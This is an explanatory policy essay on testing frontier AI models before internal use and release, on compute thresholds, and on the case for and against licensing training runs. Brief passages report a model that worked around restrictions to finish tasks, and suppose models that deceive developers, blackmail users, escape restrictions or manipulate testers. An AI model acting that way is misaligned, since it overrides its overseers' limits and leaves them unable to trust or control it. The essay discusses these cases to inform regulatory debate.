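# Government evaluation of frontier AI models before internal use and public release, and why training runs are not licensed

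## From training to release: the points at which a government can act

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading ones in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build others. A model that can write software or explain chemistry can also help someone write malware or plan an attack. The American and British governments therefore now test some of the most capable models, often before the public can use them.

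In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts that it began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order and was renamed by the Trump administration. CAISI's agreements with developers cover tests both before and after release. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The British institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its job as giving governments "an empirical understanding" of how safe these systems are. Its staff think the science is too new for a test to certify that a system is safe.

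A government can act at three broad points: when a company trains a model, when it first uses the model internally, and when it offers the model to others. So far, governments have mostly tested models shortly before release. Following a model from its first data to its last update helps show why the choice of point matters.

### The life of a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made of many simple, connected calculating units. Its weights are a very long list of numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computer chips can run the model.

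The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet, and then pretrain a neural network on it. During pretraining, the network makes predictions about the data (for a language model, usually about how a text continues), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve those predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a good assistant.

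Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as the answer to a maths problem. Gains in capability used to come mainly from larger models and more pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. An official who looked only at the size of the pretraining run would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

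During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Each checkpoint is a working model that engineers can test, return to if training goes wrong, or give to colleagues to use. Testing can therefore begin long before training ends. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set out when or how often the company will run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

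Internal deployment begins when a developer uses a model for its own work, such as coding or research, rather than only testing it. External deployment makes the model available to people outside the company. In a limited preview, only selected partners get access. In a general release, any customer can send requests to the model, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. A developer can also publish the weights for download, but it then cannot take the copies back or see what people do with them.

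A model can become more capable after release, so earlier test results may understate what it can do. The developer may add web search, connect other software or fine-tune the model for a specialist field. Outsiders may also find better ways to use it, for example with a new agent framework (software that lets a model work through a long task step by step). The AI Security Institute lists both kinds of change as reasons to test again, and suggests that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals across the whole life cycle.

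### Why the stages overlap

These stages can overlap. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the safety document that a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one case in unusual detail. Because early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities, the company held the first usable version back from widespread internal use for a 24-hour review, then let staff start using it on February 24. Development continued as staff used successive versions. Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, and it adjusted the training at several points in response. It then gave the final version to a small number of outside partners for defensive cybersecurity.

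So employees were using the model before it was finished, and what happened during that use changed the rest of its training. A rule that covered only finished models would not have applied to this one until weeks after employees began to rely on it. A rule about internal use would have had to cover a checkpoint, and someone would then have needed to decide whether the next checkpoint required a new test.

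The moment of release can be just as unclear. On June 9, 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to general use. Its underlying model was the same as that of Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, according to their joint system card. The public gets the configuration with more safeguards, and vetted people and organisations get the one with fewer. Testing the public configuration shows how well the safeguards hold but not what the weights can do without them, which would matter if someone stole the weights or the company later relaxed the safeguards.

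The European Commission has dealt with the overlap by defining "a model" very broadly. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, start a model's life cycle at the beginning of the large pretraining run and include everything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after it goes on sale. If the Act treats a model as posing systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU market, the company must assess and reduce that risk throughout the life cycle, with more thorough checks before key decisions. The broad definition avoids arguments about whether version 5.1 is a new model. It also means that one legal "model" can cover weights that behave quite differently from one year to the next.

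### How to measure a training run

Any rule about training needs a way to tell a large run from a small one. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, for instance. For many language models a simple estimate works:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token. The algorithm then uses about four more to pass back through the network and work out how each weight should change.

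Take a model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of which the training run uses. At that rate, a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for six weeks. The developer has to reserve the machines well ahead, which is why the Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the large run begins.

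Both methods give rough answers. The 6 × P × D formula fits "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so the full parameter count gives too high a figure for them. The formula also leaves out work that the Commission wants companies to count, such as generating private synthetic data (text that another model writes for training), including samples the developer discards. Companies may leave out the computing they spend on safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent either way, which gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the example above. It also concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The great advantage of compute as a measure is that it can be estimated before the model exists.

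### Five kinds of duty

Governments can place different duties on a developer, though public debate often calls them all "regulation". The table lists five, from lightest to heaviest, and the points in a model's life where each could apply.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Where it could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the government, without waiting for an answer | Before or during pretraining; before internal use; at release; after a major update |
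| Publish | Show the public its safety plans or test results | At any time for a company-wide plan; usually at release for a single model |
| Be tested | Give evaluators access to the model | At any checkpoint; before internal use; before a preview or general release; after updates |
| Be approved | Wait for an official yes to a particular model | Before internal use, a preview, a general release or publication of the weights |
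| Hold a licence | Have official permission before the activity starts | Before pretraining; also before later stages, if the law reaches that far |

The EU relies on notification at the training stage. Once a company knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, giving its compute estimate in FLOP and explaining how it made the estimate. This deadline can fall before training is complete. The company may continue training because it doesn't need the Commission's approval.

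California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Outsiders can then hold the company to its framework, though the company still chooses the thresholds.

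Testing gives officials their own evidence about a model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told US agencies to design a voluntary testing framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Even mandatory testing does not by itself stop a developer from using or releasing a model, because evaluators who find a dangerous ability may have no power beyond telling the developer.

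Approval gives a government that power. An evaluation gate is a point that a model may not pass until someone has run specified tests or given a decision. No US statute creates one for frontier models, but something close to it appeared in practice in the summer of 2026. OpenAI limited its June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch. Adam Conner recounts the episode in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that Washington now effectively licenses releases. His think tank is progressive and critical of the administration, but the sequence of events does look like approval, though of a model that OpenAI had already trained.

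A training licence would require officials to decide before training begins. One older proposal, the *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, would require a developer to have permission to train high-risk models before it trains a new large model. The company that supplies the computing power would check its customers' identity, much as a bank does, and refuse the job if the developer lacked permission. Officials can look at test results when they approve a release, but before training there is no model to test, so they must judge the developer's plans, its record, its security and a forecast of what the run will produce.

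### Where permission to train is missing

Neither the EU nor the US federal government requires a licence to train an AI model. EU law comes closest, since its duties begin with the pretraining run and a company may have to report that run early, but the European Commission describes no step at which the company must wait for permission to train. In the US, Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models. The wording in the Federal Register limits only what officials may do under that section, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

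It is harder to establish what the American government asks for in practice under its voluntary framework. The administration finalised the framework in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published it.

This finding is based only on EU rules and US federal policy. China, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India and other countries were not checked, and any of them could require a permit.

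It is odd that governments put growing effort into testing models that developers have already built, while companies in both the United States and Europe can start training them without asking for permission. The companies themselves treat training as potentially harmful. Of the twelve safety policies that METR compared, eight include conditions under which the developer would halt a model's development.

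## What licensing a training run would involve, and the case for it

A training licence would require a developer to get government approval before starting a training run, which developers in the United States and Europe can now do without anyone's permission. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report, sets out one detailed design, adapted from the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft. It proposes a new federal agency for AI and describes how one model would go through the agency's approval process.

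### How a licence would work

The developer first reports how much compute it plans to use. Only runs above 10^26 FLOP need a licence, a line that no model had crossed when the proposal appeared. The agency could also call in a slightly smaller run, or one with an unusual design. The developer then files an application in five parts:

- The model: its internal design, its training data and how the company plans to deploy it.
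- The timetable: the number of operations the run will use, and when pretraining and each later stage will happen.
- Expected capabilities: the test scores the developer predicts at set checkpoints, each with a tolerance range and the reasoning behind it.
- Safety during the run: frequent tests at checkpoints, plus protections strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects.
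- Security: data centres that can withstand the attackers likely to want the weights, and similar protection for the code and staff credentials that give access to them.

The predictions get the closest scrutiny. Developers can make them because experiments have found fairly regular links, known as scaling laws, between the compute and data used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Forecasting particular skills is harder. *Certified Safe* points to a method for doing so, but the method may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

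A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior inspectors examines the application. It can demand any information it needs, and it would probably refuse a developer whose predictions it couldn't verify. If it approves the application, the licence specifies the data centres the developer may use, the timetable, the compute, and the safety and security measures. The developer then notifies the agency and starts training.

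Inspectors then check that the run is the one the developer described. Suppose the developer predicted that its model would solve 40 to 50 percent of a set of hacking problems halfway through training, and it solves 65 percent. The developer would have to revise its remaining predictions, and tighten security if the new predictions are for a much more capable model. In extreme cases the board could stop the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and still looks likely to improve substantially. The board could also pause a run if the developer would probably not have received a licence with the new forecast.

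These rules give developers a reason to forecast honestly, since they pay for protections they don't need if they predict too much and risk a pause if they predict too little. While training continues, the two sides also agree on the tests the model must pass before release, which saves time later. The licence therefore adds to a release gate rather than replacing it.

A developer could still lie about its compute or not apply for a licence, so most designs also place duties on whoever supplies the machines. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a training licence above 10^25 FLOP and a separate compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A site at that threshold would have about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and, running at half their peak speed, would need around six years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The compute licence would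 therefore cover many sites that could not realistically break the training rule on their own, though several together might.

The chips could enforce a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that need a cryptographic key to run at full capacity. Each key unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until its operator gets a new key. The paper's leading example is exported chips that someone might steal or resell, but a regulator could use the same method to halt a training run by withholding the next key.

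### The proposals of 2023

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a certain level of capability. At the hearing in May 2023, he proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. Altman didn't explain how officials would apply a capability threshold to a model that did not exist yet. Later proposals mostly based the threshold on compute instead.

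Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller argument. Its 24 contributors were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper described a licence for wide deployment and suggested that a licence for development might usefully complement it. A development licence could require good security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The government could license either the company or the particular activity.

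Anderljung and colleagues found precedents in other fields for approval at the development stage. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. In both cases the research itself can hurt people, and Anderljung and colleagues thought the same might become true of frontier AI.

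They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 and justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other methods looked inadequate. They also warned that rules written too early could reflect a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change, burden safety research and strengthen the leading companies. They supported licensing as something governments might need later, and recommended that governments build standards and expertise first.

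In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body as the first of its five pillars. Companies that developed sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, would have had to register with that body, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could also have audited licence applicants, according to *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell. The proposal reads more like a licence for a company than approval of each training run.

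Altman and the senators later shifted their emphasis away from licensing. When Altman testified again in May 2025, he praised American entrepreneurship, and Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from what he had told lawmakers two years before. One of the senators' later bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, focuses on deployment. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), developers would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information about an advanced system, including its weights, before deploying it. The bill mentions licensing only as one option for the permanent oversight system that officials would have to recommend to Congress within 360 days.

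### California's duties before training

California came closer to a law on training than Congress did, although its bill did not require a licence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol setting out how it would test the model and when it would shut everything down, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's Attorney General.

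The developer didn't have to wait for an answer. Its next duties came before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, when it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited use or release if the risk was unreasonable. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a $100 million run, those limits are $10 million and $30 million.

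The bill also placed duties on operators of computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. When a customer wanted enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. The bill differed from a licensing system mainly in that no official could refuse permission for a training run.

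Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He still agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

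These objections are about which models the bill covered. Newsom did not argue in the message that duties before training are wrong in principle. He was right that the bill would not have covered a cheap specialised model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill would still have covered a new model only if it cost more than $100 million. But the bill's burden was lighter than the message implied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that it mostly required having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

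The state laws that followed dropped the checks on computing providers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on developers.

### The 2025 proposal for an international limit

The most demanding recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban large training runs and require a licence for medium-sized ones.

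| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. For a run in the middle band, the developer's government would have to submit the training code, the data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and either could refuse approval. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. During the run, the coalition's technical body could ask for checkpoints and order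 a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

The treaty would back these limits by controlling the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around a week to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP. At the same pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take almost two years. Breaking the ban with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would therefore be very slow. To find hidden clusters, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies.

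A compute limit alone would weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into such algorithms, though they acknowledge that this is "normally a bad idea". They accept other serious drawbacks too. The treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that a government could abuse. They respond to the risk of abuse by arguing that the present course could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, which they consider a far greater threat to freedom.

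They acknowledge that the political conditions for the treaty did not exist when they wrote it, and they suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. Their case for the full treaty depends heavily on their view that nobody is on track to make superintelligence safe. Someone who thinks that problem is easier, or further off, has much less reason to accept a halt that could last decades.

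### Five arguments for acting before training

A licence would let officials inspect a developer's security before there were any weights worth stealing. A test just before release can come too late, because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, a thief can take a model before its developer deploys it. But a government can demand good security without also deciding who may train. SB 1047 tried to do this, and inspections could have strengthened its security requirement. Even *Certified Safe* allows that a new regime might begin with approval before sale and add approval before training once models become more attractive targets. The risk of theft is a very good reason for security rules at the start of training, but a weaker reason for a permit, unless officials would otherwise never check.

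A model might also do harm while its developer is still training it. Companies have outside workers test unfinished models and let their own staff use them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once such a system exists, they argue, governments must also control how people run it, which takes more intrusive checks. The best reply is that most of the danger comes from what a model can access. A developer could keep an unfinished model away from the internet and important company systems, and a regulator could require tests before staff use it. That seems more practical for today's risks, but it would fail against a model that could escape its restrictions or manipulate its testers, which is the case that worries MIRI most.

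Licensing would also let officials decide before the developer has spent the money on a training run. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024 and, from the trend at the time, projected a $1 billion run by 2027. If officials refuse a plan, the developer loses some preparation. If they refuse a finished model, it may lose the whole investment, so it has a strong reason to press for approval, and its investors and customers may join in. Yet regulators sometimes refuse expensive finished products. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a drug later found to cause birth defects. A training licence might also just shift the pressure to an earlier stage, because a company that has already bought its chips and built its data centres will fight for permission to use them. The argument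 for deciding early is plausible, but it is based on incentives, not on evidence of how AI regulators behave.

A more ambitious argument concerns competition. A company that fears superintelligence may still build it because it expects a rival to do so otherwise, which Scher and colleagues call a collective action problem. A limit on training would apply to this race directly, whereas companies could keep racing internally under a release gate. But the limit would have to bind rivals too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An ordinary licence might not slow anyone, since a regulator could approve every application. Slowing development would require a cap or a regulator prepared to refuse. Governments can also slow development in other ways, such as by limiting the compute that companies use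 for research.

Large training runs are also easier to see than the many uses of a finished model, which may serve millions of people and, if stolen or published, can run almost anywhere. Training runs have needed thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) adds that officials can estimate a run's compute beforehand and verify it afterwards. Caputo (2025) credits this visibility to the years when companies improved their models mainly by making pretraining larger, which let regulators follow the chips and the energy. This visibility fades as progress depends less on pretraining. Locating a data centre is also easier than knowing what its chips are doing, and Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to find out.

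### Who still wants licences or caps

It is unclear how much organised support training licences or caps still had in 2026. The clearest requests came in 2025 from groups that fear human extinction. ControlAI wanted licences for developers and computing providers, while Scher and colleagues wanted their cap on training. Late that year, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The statement leaves open whether licences should be used to achieve this.

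Some of the same people will accept weaker measures in the meantime. In MIRI's article on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a staff member writing in a personal capacity welcomed the bill as "a great first step" even though it acts only at deployment. The writer wanted the bill changed to require disclosure of information before training and before internal use, which would tell the government about a run without giving it the power to stop one.

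## Why most proposals wait for a finished model

Most recent American proposals would let a company train a model without permission and have the model tested afterward. Their supporters often say that governments should regulate the use of AI, not its development, but they mean different things by this. Some want rules only for the people and businesses that use AI. Others want a finished model to pass an evaluation before it is released to the public. Neither group would require a permit for training, and they share many arguments.

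### What officials can know before training

Officials deciding whether to license a training run would have to rely on a forecast, because there would be no model to test yet. Scaling laws are good at predicting perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but a regulator would care more about whether the model could break into a power company's network.

Researchers try to bridge this gap by training small models, giving them a task and fitting a curve to the results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe what such a curve looks like in the best case:

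y = a × e^(c × x) + b

Here y is the model's score on the task, x is its perplexity, and a, b and c are numbers that researchers fit to the small models. If the curve holds for larger models, researchers can forecast a model's score from its forecast perplexity. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, scores fell as perplexity improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

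Frontier developers may do better than 39 percent. The tasks were ordinary public benchmarks, many of the models were tiny by today's standards, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods might overcome some of the difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also describes evidence that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. An inspector could use this to tell when an unfinished model had become as capable as one that testers had already evaluated. But a frontier run is usually meant to produce a more capable model than that, often with new data.

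Supporters of licensing can reply that a rough forecast is enough. *Certified Safe* would accept wide tolerance ranges for an unusually novel model and have the developer refine them during training. That is sensible, but the useful information would then come from tests at checkpoints, which is a better argument for monitoring a run than for deciding in advance whether to allow it.

Officials can learn far more from a finished model than from a plan for one, though they still can't learn everything before release. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that nobody can certify how a system will behave with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

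### Harm and the people who use a model

Many harms need someone to use the model. A fraudster has to contact the victims, for example, and a hacker has to choose a target. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes a person who attacks someone with one, but no special law governs how companies make hammers. Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a web browser or word processor can't ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, and that if the law held creators responsible, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make such tools.

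This argument is persuasive for ordinary fraud, since the police can pursue the fraudster under existing law. It is much weaker for a harm that no punishment could undo, such as an engineered pandemic. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that someone who mainly fears irreversible mistakes has good reason to focus on the developer. The developer knows most about the warning signs and can respond before a dangerous ability spreads.

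Some harms may not need a malicious user. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) considers a model that deceives its developer or blackmails its users. A model with such tendencies probably acquired them in training, and users have little chance of detecting them, so rules for users would do little good. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to judge during training. So even if the danger begins in training, officials may not be able to see it in a training plan. They would do better to examine the model closely as soon as it can be examined.

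Rules for users can also be a heavier burden than rules for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of House Bill 1709, which Texas considered in 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when they used AI in decisions that affected access to jobs, loans or insurance. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A government evaluation requirement for a handful of frontier models would directly affect far fewer businesses.

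### Research, newcomers and foreign rivals

Training is also how companies do research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it paid for the final runs that produced released models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending included trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These estimates are rough, and they measure spending rather than the number of computing operations.

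How much a licence would interfere with this work depends on the threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, most experiments would probably be too small to need permission. The 10^22 limit in MIRI's draft treaty would, by design, bring officials into everyday research. A high threshold removes much of the objection but leaves most of a company's research computing outside the licence.

Even the largest training runs don't always go to plan. Anthropic changed the training of Claude Mythos Preview several times after seeing how the model behaved. A licence that fixed every detail might have required a new approval for each change, while a looser one would have left officials with an outdated plan. Some large runs also produce models that nobody uses, and licensing those runs would protect the public only from theft or an accident during training. Supporters of licensing can answer that these are the risks they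 want it to address.

Requiring permits may also favour companies that already have them. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an AI as Normal Technology essay from when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of apps then depended on one model, attackers could exploit the same flaw in all of them. *Certified Safe* supports licensing but concedes that the process could be too burdensome for small companies and new entrants.

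A high threshold helps here too, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can usually pay for lawyers. A well-funded newcomer would still be at a disadvantage, because officials deciding before training would have to rely partly on the company's record, and an established developer has a longer one. Once a model is finished, they can look at its test results, whoever made it. Release gates attract the same suspicion, however. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic's call for one would bring accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance.

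Training licences are also hard to apply across borders. A company could train its model in a country that doesn't require a permit, and foreign rivals might never need one. A rule that applies at release can cover every model offered in the country, wherever it was trained. A government could refuse to allow the release of models from unlicensed runs, but it would then be enforcing its training licence at release. Nobody knows how much training would move abroad, since neither the United States nor the EU has tried such a licence.

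Enforcement would also get harder as training became cheaper. AI as Normal Technology noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and concluded that licensing would gain a delay of a few years at most. This is a strong objection to licensing meant to permanently prevent an ability from being developed. It is weaker if the aim is to supervise whichever runs are largest at the time, or if the government could use the delay well.

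### A worked example

Whether officials should refuse a training run depends heavily on forecasts and on the size of the possible harm, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a planned run has a 5 percent chance of producing an unfit model, meaning one that a government should not let anyone use. Suppose also that society loses 100 units of benefit if officials refuse a run that would have produced a good model.

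If officials wait instead, a release gate stops every unfit model that reaches it. But an unfit model has a 2 percent chance of escaping before it reaches the gate, perhaps through theft, and an escape causes harm H, measured in the same units. This comparison leaves out the costs of training and testing.

Refusing the run loses 0.95 × 100 = 95 units on average. Waiting loses 0.05 × 0.02 × H, or 0.001 × H. So blanket refusal is better only if H is more than 95,000, which is 950 times the benefit of a good model.

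Now suppose officials have a forecast that flags 80 percent of the runs that would produce an unfit model, but also 10 percent of the runs that would produce a good one. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 would go wrong, and the forecast flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 good runs. Refusing all the flagged runs loses 95 × 100 = 9,500 units and prevents 40 × 0.02 × H = 0.8 × H of expected harm. That is worth doing if H is more than 11,875.

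A forecast that flagged good and bad runs equally often would be useless, and the answer would still be 95,000. The power to refuse is therefore much more useful if officials can predict dangerous abilities, but Lourie and colleagues found such forecasts unreliable.

A licence could also allow every run but require better security. Suppose the added security costs 2 units per run and cuts the chance of escape from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected harm then falls by 0.05 × 0.015 × H = 0.00075 × H, so the security is worth its cost if H is more than about 2,670.

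| Policy | Average cost per run | Expected harm avoided per run | Better than waiting if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every run | 95 | 0.001 × H | 95,000 |
| Refuse only flagged runs | 9.5 | 0.0008 × H | 11,875 |
| Allow every run, with better security | 2 | 0.00075 × H | about 2,670 |

The security conditions avoid three-quarters of the expected harm at about a fiftieth of the cost of blanket refusal, and a law could impose them without requiring a licence.

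The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the release gate missed one in ten of the unfit models that reached it, and each of these also caused harm H, the expected harm from waiting would be 0.0059 × H. Blanket refusal would then be better once H passed about 16,100. If instead half of the prevented harm would happen anyway because a rival trained a similar model, H would have to exceed 190,000 for blanket refusal to be better.

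People who disagree about licences often disagree about H. Someone who thinks an escaped model could kill everyone will put H far above all these figures and may want to refuse every run. Someone who expects an expensive cyberattack at worst will prefer to wait for the finished model, perhaps with tighter security.

### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with AI. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles without waiting for government approval. Medicines and nuclear technology do need approval, but at different stages.

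An aircraft maker can design and build a prototype without official approval, but it needs a special certificate to fly it, even for tests. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the approvals the maker then needs to sell the aircraft: a type certificate, which covers the design and all its parts, and a production certificate, which lets the company make copies. An unfinished aircraft on the ground endangers very few people. If training a model is like building the prototype, the comparison supports letting developers train models without approval. The test flight is more like the moment when employees first give the model real work or connect it to important systems, so the comparison also supports a check before internal use as well as one before release.

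The comparison with aircraft certification is weaker after approval. A certified aircraft keeps the same basic design, whereas a developer can change a model every few weeks. Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024. A government could withdraw a model that runs on its developer's machines, but not weights that people have already downloaded.

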